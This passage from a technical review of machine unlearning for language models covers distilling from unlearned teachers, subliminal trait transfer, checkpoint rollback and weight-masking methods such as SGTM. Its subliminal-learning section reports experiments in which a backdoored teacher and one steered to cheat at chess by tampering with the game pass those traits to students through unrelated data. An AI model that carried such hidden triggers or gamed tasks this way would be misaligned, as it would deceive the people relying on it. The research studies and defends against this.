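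The numerical format in which a developer saves the teacher may also matter. Developers usually train models with 32-bit weights but often store and run them in a 16-bit format, which rounds away very small changes. In two of Proud and Fram's runs on Perl, the 16-bit copies lost between about half and six-sevenths of the suppression measured during training. Developers should therefore test the teacher in the format they will use for distillation.

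### Does the method need fewer labels than filtering?

Lee and colleagues say that needing few labels is a major advantage over filtering, which they consider often infeasible because it requires labels for the whole corpus.

The commenter who had criticised the cost also disputed this. A developer can label a small set of documents, train a classifier on them, and let the classifier label the rest. The amount of labelling by people is the same in both cases, since the small set trains either the classifier or the suppressed model. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter this way, using labelled documents equal in number to about 0.05% of their corpus. Filtering still requires running a keyword list or small classifier over the whole corpus, but distillation requires running a full-sized teacher over its training text, which takes far more computing per document.

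The commenter went further and argued that an RMU-treated model acts as a filter, because it produces noise on harmful text and behaves like the original model everywhere else. Distilling it should then have roughly the same effect as using a classifier to decide where the student copies the original model and where it learns noise. Lee and colleagues replied that the small differences in the suppressed model's predictions on harmless text may be important, because the original model's predictions there can reveal part of the target. Neither side had tested this, and the commenter was only about 60% confident.

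Lee and colleagues' better argument is that a developer finds out earlier whether the removal has worked. A developer can unlearn a teacher many times, test each version, and start the compute-intensive distillation only when one is satisfactory. With filtering, the effect on the model becomes clear only after pretraining, as Chen and colleagues found when a filter that had looked accurate failed. Unlearning also lets the developer target an ability directly, even if it arises from a combination of documents that all look harmless.

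The commenter replied that tests of a suppressed model can also mislead. A model that fails to help with a weapon in conversation may still predict the relevant pretraining text correctly, and a student would learn from those predictions. The developer could test the teacher on such text, but would then need examples of it, as the developer of a filter does. Proud and Fram's geography experiment shows how easily a test in a single format can miss what a model still knows.

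Unlearn-then-distill therefore needs fewer labels than labelling every document by hand, but it saves few compared with the filters that developers actually build. Its advantage is that developers can choose a target after pretraining, once they have seen what the model can do. It could also be cheap for companies that already distill large models into smaller ones, since they would only have to add the unlearning. They typically distill before teaching a model to follow instructions, so they would need a suppressed teacher by that stage. Lee and colleagues' students were all the same size as their teachers. UNDO builds the student from the teacher's own weights, so a smaller student would need a different starting point.

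## Can removed knowledge pass from teacher to student?

Unlearn-then-distill relies on the assumption that a student learns only what its teacher's outputs show. Since 2025, several studies have found that students can pick up traits from their teachers through data unrelated to those traits. None of these studies used a teacher that had unlearned a domain such as virology, so their evidence on that case is indirect.

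### How a trait passes through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any reply that isn't in the right format. They then fine-tune a student on the numbers. The student is normally a copy of the same model without the instruction, yet after training it often names the cat as its favourite animal. It did so 87% of the time in one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026).

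The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why. A simplified version needs only one training step. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ that gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η,

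student's change ≈ η × JᵀJΔ,

and the overlap between the two models' changes is

Δ · (student's change) ≈ η × ‖JΔ‖².

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, either moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it unchanged. When the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

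In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that the instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding one fixed vector to its activations, and that fine-tuning teaches the student a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why subliminal learning rarely transfers a trait from one model to another.

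Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not with training the whole model. Feng and colleagues also saw no effect when they trained the whole model on 25,800 number sequences, but with 500,000 the preference passed strongly. Distilling a new language model involves training all its weights on far more text than that, so the absence of the effect in small experiments isn't very reassuring.

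### Preferences, backdoors and skills

Most studies test simple preferences, and these pass to the student imprecisely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of the paper's 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students trained on numbers from a teacher that hated cats mostly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. When asked which animal they loved, they named the cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

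In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. They trained one teacher to count letters and another to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no model could have met in pretraining. A third teacher had a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. They steered a fourth to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. They trained the students on number sequences, word lists or answers to ordinary instructions, after removing anything related to the trait.

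| Trait | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (original model) |
| Predicting the random network (share of variation explained) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 (best linear formula) |
| French after a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (after a man's name) |
| Attempts to cheat at chess | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (original model) |

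Of these tests, the random network comes closest to testing whether a student can learn something it never knew. The student learned part of the network when trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When trained only on text sampled from the teacher, it learned the format of the answers but none of the content. Sampled text did transfer letter counting, which the original model could already do a little.

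These results show that more than preferences can pass from teacher to student. However, the teachers could all do the task when asked, whereas an unlearned teacher should fail at it. Any leak from an unlearned teacher would have to come from traces of the old knowledge in its predictions on other subjects. None of these studies tested whether a body of facts, such as the findings of particular virology papers, can pass in this way.

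### Does a fresh student avoid the problem?

Some results suggest that removed knowledge passes from teacher to student only if they share starting weights, in which case a student with random starting weights would not acquire it. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to a student from a different model family, the student scored 9.5%, no better than before.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that shared weights help a great deal in passing a trait from teacher to student but aren't necessary. They used number sequences to pass animal preferences between small pretrained models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and training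 data order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

When Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities, as unlearn-then-distill does, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Among the small models they compared most closely, students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage in picking up the preference. Much of this signal was fairly direct, since the biased teachers ranked words related to their preferred animal among the ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did, even though the training text didn't mention the animal.

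All these students had some pretraining, but a fresh student has none. Tang and colleagues found that a student taken 2,000 steps into its 143,000-step pretraining acquired almost nothing from well-trained teachers, but that students could acquire a preference by step 4,000. A fresh student would therefore probably become receptive soon, since it keeps training on the teacher's outputs as it develops.

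Training a randomly initialized student should lower the risk that removed knowledge passes to it, but not eliminate that risk. In Lee and colleagues' tests on small models, some of these students relearned Korean or arithmetic almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data, which suggests that the amount passed on can be small.

### How much noise would make a damaged copy safe?

UNDO is a harder case because its student starts as a shrunken, noisy copy of the teacher, so the difference Δ between them is the damage done by the shrinking and noise. By the argument above, imitating the teacher would tend to repair that damage, including in weights that still hold the removed knowledge. But the argument holds only for small differences, so it doesn't determine which value of the mixing coefficient α would be safe.

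A rough calculation shows how much of the teacher remains. If the noise is about as large as the weights before scaling and unrelated to them, the cosine similarity between the student's starting weights and the teacher's is

(1 − α) / √((1 − α)² + (αβ)²),

where β is the noise scale. A value of 1 means that the two sets of weights point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With β = 0.1, the similarity is 0.99 at α = 0.6 and still 0.93 at α = 0.8. With β = 1, it is 0.55 at α = 0.6. Only α = 1 removes the shared weights entirely.

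If this similarity brought back much of the removed knowledge, a larger β should have made UNDO's students more resistant to relearning. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a larger β made little difference at most settings, and students made with the highest values of α were as resistant as models trained on perfectly filtered data. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were very small, and the relearning tests can't show whether knowledge passed from the teacher or survived the damage.

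No experiment seems to have measured subliminal transfer at different values of α. In the closest one, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added noise to the weights of two models, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one and 1.3 times as strong in the other. But they used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, so the two still matched. A direct test for UNDO would damage only the student, then distill the unlearned teacher into one copy of it and an oracle model into another. If the first copy relearned the target faster, the difference would be due to the teacher.

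### Can full probabilities reveal memorised facts?

A teacher's full probabilities, also called *soft labels*, carry more information than the text it writes. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that this information can include facts about examples the student never sees.

Their simplest case is a linear model with 1,600 weights. It memorises about 2,000 random inputs, each with an arbitrary yes-or-no label, so there is no pattern to learn. The model's score for an input x is w · x, where w is its list of weights. A student given the scores for 80% of the inputs has about 1,600 equations for 1,600 unknown weights. Solving them recovers the teacher's weights exactly, so the student also gives the right labels for the other 400 inputs. Yes-or-no labels alone would reveal nothing about those 400. The solution is the same whatever weights the student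 starts with, so starting from fresh weights does not prevent the transfer here.

Behrens and Zdeborová found a weaker version of this in GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorised 6,000 random number sequences, each assigned to one of 1,000 arbitrary classes. Students trained on its soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively. Guessing would get 0.1% right. The researchers used a high temperature, which makes the small probabilities count for more. In simpler networks, removing the smallest probabilities from the soft labels made the students worse at classifying unseen examples.

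The GPT-2 teacher still gave the right class when asked, so this doesn't mean that an unlearned teacher would pass on virology. If a teacher no longer gives an answer in any form, a student that copies its behaviour perfectly won't give it either. The risk comes from incomplete unlearning, as in Proud and Fram's experiment, where models that seemed to have lost geographical facts still recognised the right answers in a list. Behrens and Zdeborová's results suggest that a student might learn some of those facts even if the distillation text never asks about them. Natural language is much less tidy than their data, and nobody has measured how much a student would learn this way.

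Soft labels also make it harder to clean the data, because the teacher's probabilities could reveal examples that a filter on the text had missed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) therefore used sampled text to train the students whose data was meant to contain no visible examples of the teacher's unusual behaviour.

### Distillation and memorised text

For a publisher's archive, the main worry is that the student will reproduce articles word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that distillation reduces this risk. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text, then used the same passages to distil it into a student with 1.4 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given the passage's first 50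 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly.

The student memorised 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary model hadn't, and the student memorised only 18 of these. Nearly everything the student memorised was simple, repetitive text that the teacher and the ordinary model had also memorised. Borkar and colleagues think that ordinary training forces a small model to make confident predictions on text that is hard to predict, while soft labels allow its predictions to stay uncertain.

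They then removed the 706 passages that the student had memorised and distilled again from the same teacher. The new student memorised four passages in total. Removing the target text from the distillation data therefore seems to prevent most copying, even when the teacher still retains the text. But this test measures only recitation, and a model can retain the facts an article reported without being able to recite it.

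When Borkar and colleagues instead trained a student on text the teacher had written, the student inherited 50 of the teacher's own memorised passages, 2.7 times as many as with soft labels. In the random-network experiment, by contrast, soft labels passed on more than text did. A teacher that writes out a memorised passage gives its student an exact copy to learn from, whereas text conveys a skill only weakly. Which form of distillation is safer may therefore depend on whether the developer wants to remove memorised wording or an ability.

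### What can developers do about it?

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested *liminal training*, which penalises the student for moving its predictions away from those of the original model. The penalty starts strong and falls to zero by the end of training. They fine-tuned five models on worked mathematics solutions from teacher models that had a favourite animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.32 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.85.

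Liminal training reduced the average accuracy gain on a mathematics test only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2, although one model's gain fell by 7.3 points. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers were less reliable.

Feng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about such restraints. In their experiments, penalties on changes to the weights made the hidden preference pass more strongly. In a related setting, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's predictions had the same effect. The studies differ in the kind, strength and timing of the penalty, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

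Liminal training is also a poor fit for unlearn-then-distill. It keeps the student close to the model it started from, but a fresh student starts from random weights and has no useful predictions to preserve. Keeping the student close to the original model instead would teach it the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

Leaving target words out of the soft labels is more practical. When Tang and colleagues excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the training loss, much less of the preference passed to the student, and almost none did when the teacher was smaller than the student. A developer removing virology could do the same with a list of technical terms, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues compiled for their filter. The student would then learn less about those words, many of which also appear in ordinary medicine.

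Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens is a less promising way to block transfer. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect it would stop memorised facts from passing to the student, because these seem to depend on the small probabilities. But when Tang and colleagues kept only the top 5 to 30 tokens, preferences passed most strongly.

A developer can also inspect the distillation data for hidden signals. Hu and colleagues' method searches for the instruction that best explains a set of outputs, and in 18 of 20 runs it identified the animal the teacher had been told to love. An unlearned teacher has no such instruction to find, so for unlearn-then-distill, a relearning test on the finished student is more informative. It detects leftover knowledge regardless of how the student acquired it.

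## Can a developer return to an earlier checkpoint instead of starting over?

In *rollback*, the developer loads a checkpoint saved before the first target document entered training, then repeats the rest of training without the target documents. The checkpoint contains nothing learned from those documents, so there is no hidden knowledge to suppress and no teacher model that could pass it on.

The developer first has to find the target documents, as they would for data filtering, and look up when training used each one. They then resume training without those documents from the last checkpoint saved before the first was used. This requires the optimiser's running averages from that checkpoint as well as the weights. The developer also has to repeat every later stage, including annealing and fine-tuning. The final model has exactly unlearned the listed documents, although it may still learn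 the same facts from other text. The compute required depends almost entirely on when the first target document appeared in training.

### How much of the run does rollback save?

Suppose that k target documents sit at random positions in the training run. They divide it into k + 1 stretches of equal average length, and only the first stretch is free of their influence. On average,

share of training saved = 1 / (k + 1).

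Returning to a checkpoint from before the first unwanted document saves, on average, half the run if there is one such document, 10% if there are nine, and 1% if there are 99. In the earlier example, 300 people had 3,000 pages between them, so returning to a checkpoint would save 0.03% of the run. For the K2 Team's largest model, that is about 5 billion of the 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens.

Actual savings are smaller because the last clean checkpoint usually comes some way before the first target document. Repeating data reduces them further. If training goes through the corpus twice, even a single target document first appears in the first half of the run, so returning to a checkpoint saves only a quarter of the run on average.

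*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) measured this in a short training run of 1,266 steps on 20,256 blocks of Wikipedia text, with a checkpoint every 250 steps.

| Blocks to remove | Where they appeared | Restart from step | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Early | 0 | 100% |
| 203 | Middle | 250 | 80% |
| 203 | Late | 750 | 41% |
| 1,013 | Scattered at random | 0 | 100% |

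Removing 20 early blocks took more than twice as much training as removing 203 late ones. A domain such as virology appears in pretraining text from the start, so it resembles the case in the last row.

### Splitting the data into shards

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, which splits the training data into S shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. The models vote on every answer, but deleting a document affects only the model trained on its shard.

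Within each shard, training begins on one slice of the data and adds the others one at a time, with a checkpoint saved before each addition. To delete an example, the developer can return to the checkpoint saved before its slice was added and retrain from there. On average, this makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times as fast as retraining the whole shard, because the developer still has to repeat the later stages, which cover more data and take longer.

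If k documents are scattered at random, the expected share of shards that contain at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k.

With 20 shards, removing one document affects 5% of them, removing ten affects 40%, and removing 50 affects 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For 50 documents, sharding still saves more than rollback in a single model, which would save only 2%, but its saving shrinks as more documents are removed. According to *Machine Unlearning*, the saving largely disappears once the number of documents exceeds three times the number of shards, which is 60 documents here.

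More shards would raise that limit, but each model would then learn from less data. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over 5 percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of images, a single model had the right category among its top five guesses 93% of the time. SISA's accuracy on this measure was 16 points lower on average when its models voted, and 12 points lower when the developer averaged their predictions.

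For a language model, the loss could be severe. Splitting the K2 Team's pretraining corpus into 20 shards would leave each model with 755 billion tokens, and the developer would have to run all 20 to produce an answer. Qiu and colleagues report that versions of SISA for language models therefore mostly further train an existing base model. Some train and store only small added components for each shard. This makes it practical to delete data used in the later training, but the base model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining.

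### What if the target entered training late?

Rollback works best when the target is confined to annealing or fine-tuning. Suppose a company licenses a publisher's archive, uses it only in annealing, and later loses the licence. It can go back to the end of pretraining and repeat annealing with other text, though it would also have to repeat the fine-tuning that followed. For the K2 Team's largest model, annealing accounted for about 11% of the tokens used in pretraining and annealing combined. If the archive had appeared only in fine-tuning, the company could keep the annealed model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

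Developers often give specialist material a larger share of annealing, late in training, but earlier training may also include it. O'Brien and colleagues' strong biology filter removed similar shares of their pretraining and annealing documents. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens of pretraining text and less than 5 billion tokens of annealing text. Repeating only the unfiltered model's annealing, with filtered data, would then remove about a tenth of this material.

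Many of those documents were harmless, and the most expert papers may have been concentrated in annealing, so returning to the checkpoint could remove more than a tenth of the dangerous knowledge. But the checkpoint would still contain a good deal of knowledge about viruses, and Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment suggests that a model rebuilt from it would relearn the subject faster than a model that had never been trained on the subject. The same problem can arise when a developer wants to remove a publisher's articles but the pretraining corpus contained copies of them.

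### Can a developer repeat a run exactly?

Two runs from the same checkpoint normally end with different weights, but a company that has to show an auditor what it did may want to reproduce the weights exactly. Abdullah X built a system that can replay a run and reproduce the final model bit for bit.

The system has to be in place before training starts. It writes a 32-byte record for each *microbatch*, the small group of examples that the processor handles at once. The record contains the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and a few values for checking the rest. A separate list gives the order of the examples. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the records and the list took up 4.1 megabytes, about 0.04% of the size of one checkpoint. The developer also has to keep the checkpoints and use the same software and type of processor for the replay.

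To delete a document, the developer replaces its text in the training data with a dummy example that has zero weight. The remaining examples keep their positions, random seeds and learning rates. The system adds up the losses of the examples in each step instead of averaging them, so the dummy example doesn't change how much the others count. Two runs that start from the same state and receive identical inputs at every step must then end in the same state.

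Abdullah X tested this on three models. In the largest test, the replay left out 1,013 of 20,256 examples. The result matched a separate run with the same examples blanked out, both in all 2,775,208,960 of the model's stored numbers and in the state of the optimiser. The two runs shared most of their code, so the match can't rule out an error common to both.

The deletion is exact only when compared with a training run that leaves gaps where the removed examples were. Ordinary retraining would close those gaps, which changes how the examples are grouped and how many steps the run takes. When Abdullah X closed the gaps in training a model with 160 million parameters, the final weights were different in all four deletions tested. Both runs exclude the target, and neither is the only correct version of training without it. A developer who claims exact deletion therefore has to specify which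 run the claim refers to.

The tests also differ greatly from commercial pretraining, since each used a single processor to continue training a model that others had pretrained. Replay saves no compute when the target is scattered, and in the largest test it took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The list of examples can also create a privacy problem if its labels identify the people who asked for deletion.

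An exact deletion may also make little visible difference. One of the three models was a Llama 3.2 model with about 1 billion parameters, which Abdullah X trained on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors. After a replay without 400 of the pairs, the model scored almost the same as before on a test of forgetting. The learning rate was very low, so the model may have learned little about those authors. Abdullah X didn't test the model before this training, so can't confirm this.

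No form of rollback can recall a model the developer has already released. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that comparing the old model with an exactly retrained one can reveal more of the deleted text than the old model does alone.

### Going back only part of the way

If the first target document appeared too early in training for rollback to save much, a developer could instead use a later checkpoint, even though it has already learned something from the target. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) shows how to do this with a mathematical guarantee. The developer goes back K steps from the end of training, trains for K steps on the remaining data, and adds random noise to the final weights. The noise hides any remaining difference between this model and a fully retrained one.

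The guarantee, called (ε, δ) *certified unlearning*, comes from research on privacy. For any set A of possible models,

P(rewound model is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in A) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, for example, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Someone who examined the weights could hardly tell which procedure had produced them.

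The difficulty is how much noise this takes. The original proof covers only gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical for a large model. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended it to training on small random batches. In one version, which keeps the weights within a fixed region, the average distance between the rewound and retrained models is at most

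(2Gm / nL) × [(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K].

Here m is the number of examples to remove and n is the total, so the bound grows with the share removed. η is the learning rate, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and L limits how quickly they change as the weights change. The noise has to be proportional to this distance. If K = T, the procedure is a full retraining and needs no noise.

If ηL is 0.01 and the developer rewinds half of a 100-step run, the part in square brackets is about 1.06. For a 10,000-step run, it is about 10^41 even if the developer rewinds all but one step, and that much noise would destroy any model. The formula describes the worst case, in which a small early difference grows at every step, and real training runs probably diverge much less. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so this one is of little use for long training runs. The guarantee is much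 more useful for simple models whose loss curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum, because the number of steps to rewind levels off as training gets longer.

Mu and Klabjan tested rewinding on a small network for hospital records and on an image model that classified celebrities as male or female. They removed the data of some patients or celebrities, 1% to 2% of the total. For the image model, they rewound less than a tenth of the steps and added a fixed amount of noise. The model's score on the removed people's photographs fell from 0.999 to 0.924, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Full retraining gave 0.946. The rewound model's score on new photographs also fell, from 0.984 to 0.948, so its lower score on the removed people's photographs doesn't mean that it forgot more than the retrained model.

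In the later study, rewinding without noise again lowered the image model's performance on the removed photographs but barely moved its weights closer to those of a retrained model. Neither study tested a language model.

### Using an old checkpoint to correct the finished model

A developer can also keep the finished model and use the old checkpoint only to estimate what the target documents did to it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call their version of this *Model State Arithmetic*, or MSA. They take a checkpoint with weights θ₀ from before the target appeared, fine-tune it on the forget set to get θ₁, and record the change in every weight:

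forget vector = θ₁ − θ₀.

They then subtract this change from the finished model:

unlearned weights = finished weights − α × forget vector + β × retain vector.

The retain vector is the corresponding change from fine-tuning on a sample of the retain set, and α and β control the size of each correction. Suppose fine-tuning on the forget set moves one weight in the old checkpoint from 0.30 to 0.34, and the same weight is 0.52 in the finished model. With α = 1 and no retain vector, the method subtracts the change of 0.04, and the weight becomes 0.48. The compute required depends on the size of the forget set, not on how much training followed the checkpoint.

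An older method, the *task vector*, computes the forget vector from the finished model. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this works less well because the finished model has already been trained on the documents, so further training on them doesn't accurately reflect their original effect.

The main tests of MSA used OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. After pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens, the model was trained on TOFU, and MSA was then used to try to remove what it had learned about 10% of the fictional authors. Another language model judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, an oracle model's answer, or a wrong answer.

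| Model | No longer gives the true answer | Answers like the oracle | Still knows the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 2.2 trillion | 76% | 40% | 85% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3.7 trillion | 83% | 44% | 85% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
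| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

A checkpoint from about 300 billion tokens before the target worked as well as one from immediately before the target. With a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens before, the greatest distance, the model lost much of its knowledge of the other authors. RMU was better at both forgetting and retention, but it often refused to answer questions about the removed authors, which an oracle would not do. Such refusals can reveal which authors the developer removed.

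The second benchmark, RESTOR, trains a model on false statements about well-known people and other subjects, then tests whether unlearning restores its earlier knowledge. Training on the false statements lowered OLMo's accuracy from 49.8% to 37.6%. MSA raised it to 47.8% with the nearest checkpoint and to 45.7% with the most distant one, while the best other method reached 40.3%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements change the weights in a distinctive way, which even an early checkpoint can help to identify.

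On MUSE-Books, the model had to forget four of 29 books. With the nearest checkpoint, MSA reduced word-for-word copying to the level of a model that had never been trained on those four. The model scored 0.65 on knowledge of the other books, compared with 0.67 for the one never trained on the four. With the two most distant checkpoints, that score fell to 0.45–0.51. The four books also looked less familiar to the model than books it had never been trained on, which can reveal the removal.

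MSA can use a checkpoint from long before the model trained on the target data, but the checkpoint must still predate that data. In a test on a smaller Llama model, Rezaei and colleagues added further training on web text after TOFU. Checkpoints from before TOFU still gave good results, while one from after it did worse on several measures. For virology, a checkpoint from before the first relevant document would be close to untrained, and its response to virology papers would be weak evidence of their effect on a finished model. The targets in these tests were small, and none of the three benchmarks measures how fast a model relearns.

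Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, use older weights without any training on the forget set. Their method, SHIFT, moves a fine-tuned model part of the way back towards its weights before fine-tuning, then briefly trains it on the retain set. The first step weakens everything that fine-tuning taught, and the second restores what the retained data supports. What stays lost should be the forget set's contribution. If ρ is the fraction of the way back, then in a simplified model of fine-tuning,

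oracle weights = fine-tuned weights + (1/ρ) × (weights after both steps − fine-tuned weights).

Real fine-tuning is less regular, so Luong and Chen don't move the model to these weights in one step. They apply the same calculation to the model's predictions, train the model to match the result on the forget set, and repeat the process four times. UNDO also shrinks a model's weights and repairs the damage, but it moves them towards random numbers instead of towards an earlier state of the model.

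SHIFT came much closer to the oracle on TOFU than 11 other methods did, though MSA was not among them. Its average gap from the oracle on four measures of forgetting was 0.019, compared with 0.071 for NPO, the next best. Luong and Chen then fine-tuned the unlearned models on half of the removed authors and tested them on the other half. SHIFT's model stayed within 0.008 of an oracle fine-tuned the same way.

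The results on MUSE's news articles were more mixed. SHIFT lowered the score for word-for-word copying from 0.579 to 0.235, close to the target of 0.202. But it lowered the score for knowledge of the same articles only from 0.644 to 0.572, well short of the target of 0.328. The model had lost most of the wording and kept most of the facts, which might satisfy a publisher but would be no use against dangerous knowledge. Luong and Chen also limit SHIFT to what a model learned in an identifiable fine-tuning stage, because for knowledge from pretraining there may be no earlier checkpoint without it.

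## Can a model be trained so that a domain can be taken out later?

When a subject such as virology appears throughout pretraining, developers cannot return to a checkpoint from before the model saw it. A developer who has not yet started training can instead confine knowledge of the subject to a small part of the model's weights, then delete that part. The methods in this section let the model learn the subject, unlike DETER, which uses the target documents during pretraining only to suppress it.

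### Confining a subject to removable weights

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer choose which weights each example may change. The whole model still predicts the next token, but a mask blocks changes to the other weights.

Cloud and colleagues tried this with virology in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 related words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on biology papers (by 1.69). A short round of fine-tuning on web text reversed most of the increase on web text. After further fine-tuning on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

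Shilov and colleagues describe an improved version, *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, the developer sets aside a few neurons and attention heads in every layer. (Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.) The developer also sorts the training text into three groups, which the model learns from in different ways:

- On text labelled as target material, the whole model makes the prediction, but training changes only the set-aside weights.
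- On text labelled as harmless, the set-aside weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole model trains as usual.

After training, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero.

The original method blocks gradients as they pass back through the network, which also distorts the updates to weights that should learn. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones. This makes a large difference. In a test on Wikipedia, a model trained with the original method ended with about the same losses that an ordinary filtered model reached a fifth of the way through training.

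### What happens to target text without a label?

If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it as it would from any other document. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from a missed paper can still end up in the removable part. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption* and suggest that it happens in three steps. First, labelled examples create features in the removable part that are useful for the whole subject. Second, these features help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which reduces the model's errors on that text. Third, because training adjusts the model in response to its errors, it is then less likely to build the same features elsewhere.

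In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove Spanish, setting aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To see how much of it reached the rest of the model, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio between these numbers *leakage*:

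965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Leakage is 100% by definition for a filter. With SGTM, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues also looked at which weights each language would change if nothing were masked. Spanish text updated the set-aside weights much more strongly than English text did, as absorption predicts. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the remaining weights, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage.

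SGTM made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. But the model's English was only about as good as that of a model trained with a 99% filter when that model was 80% of the way through training. In tests with many error rates, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story.

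These tests probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a technical discussion on a hobby forum, and these may have less in common with the labelled ones.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test with a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and those labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. They compared SGTM with the weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter, which also removed neighbouring subjects.

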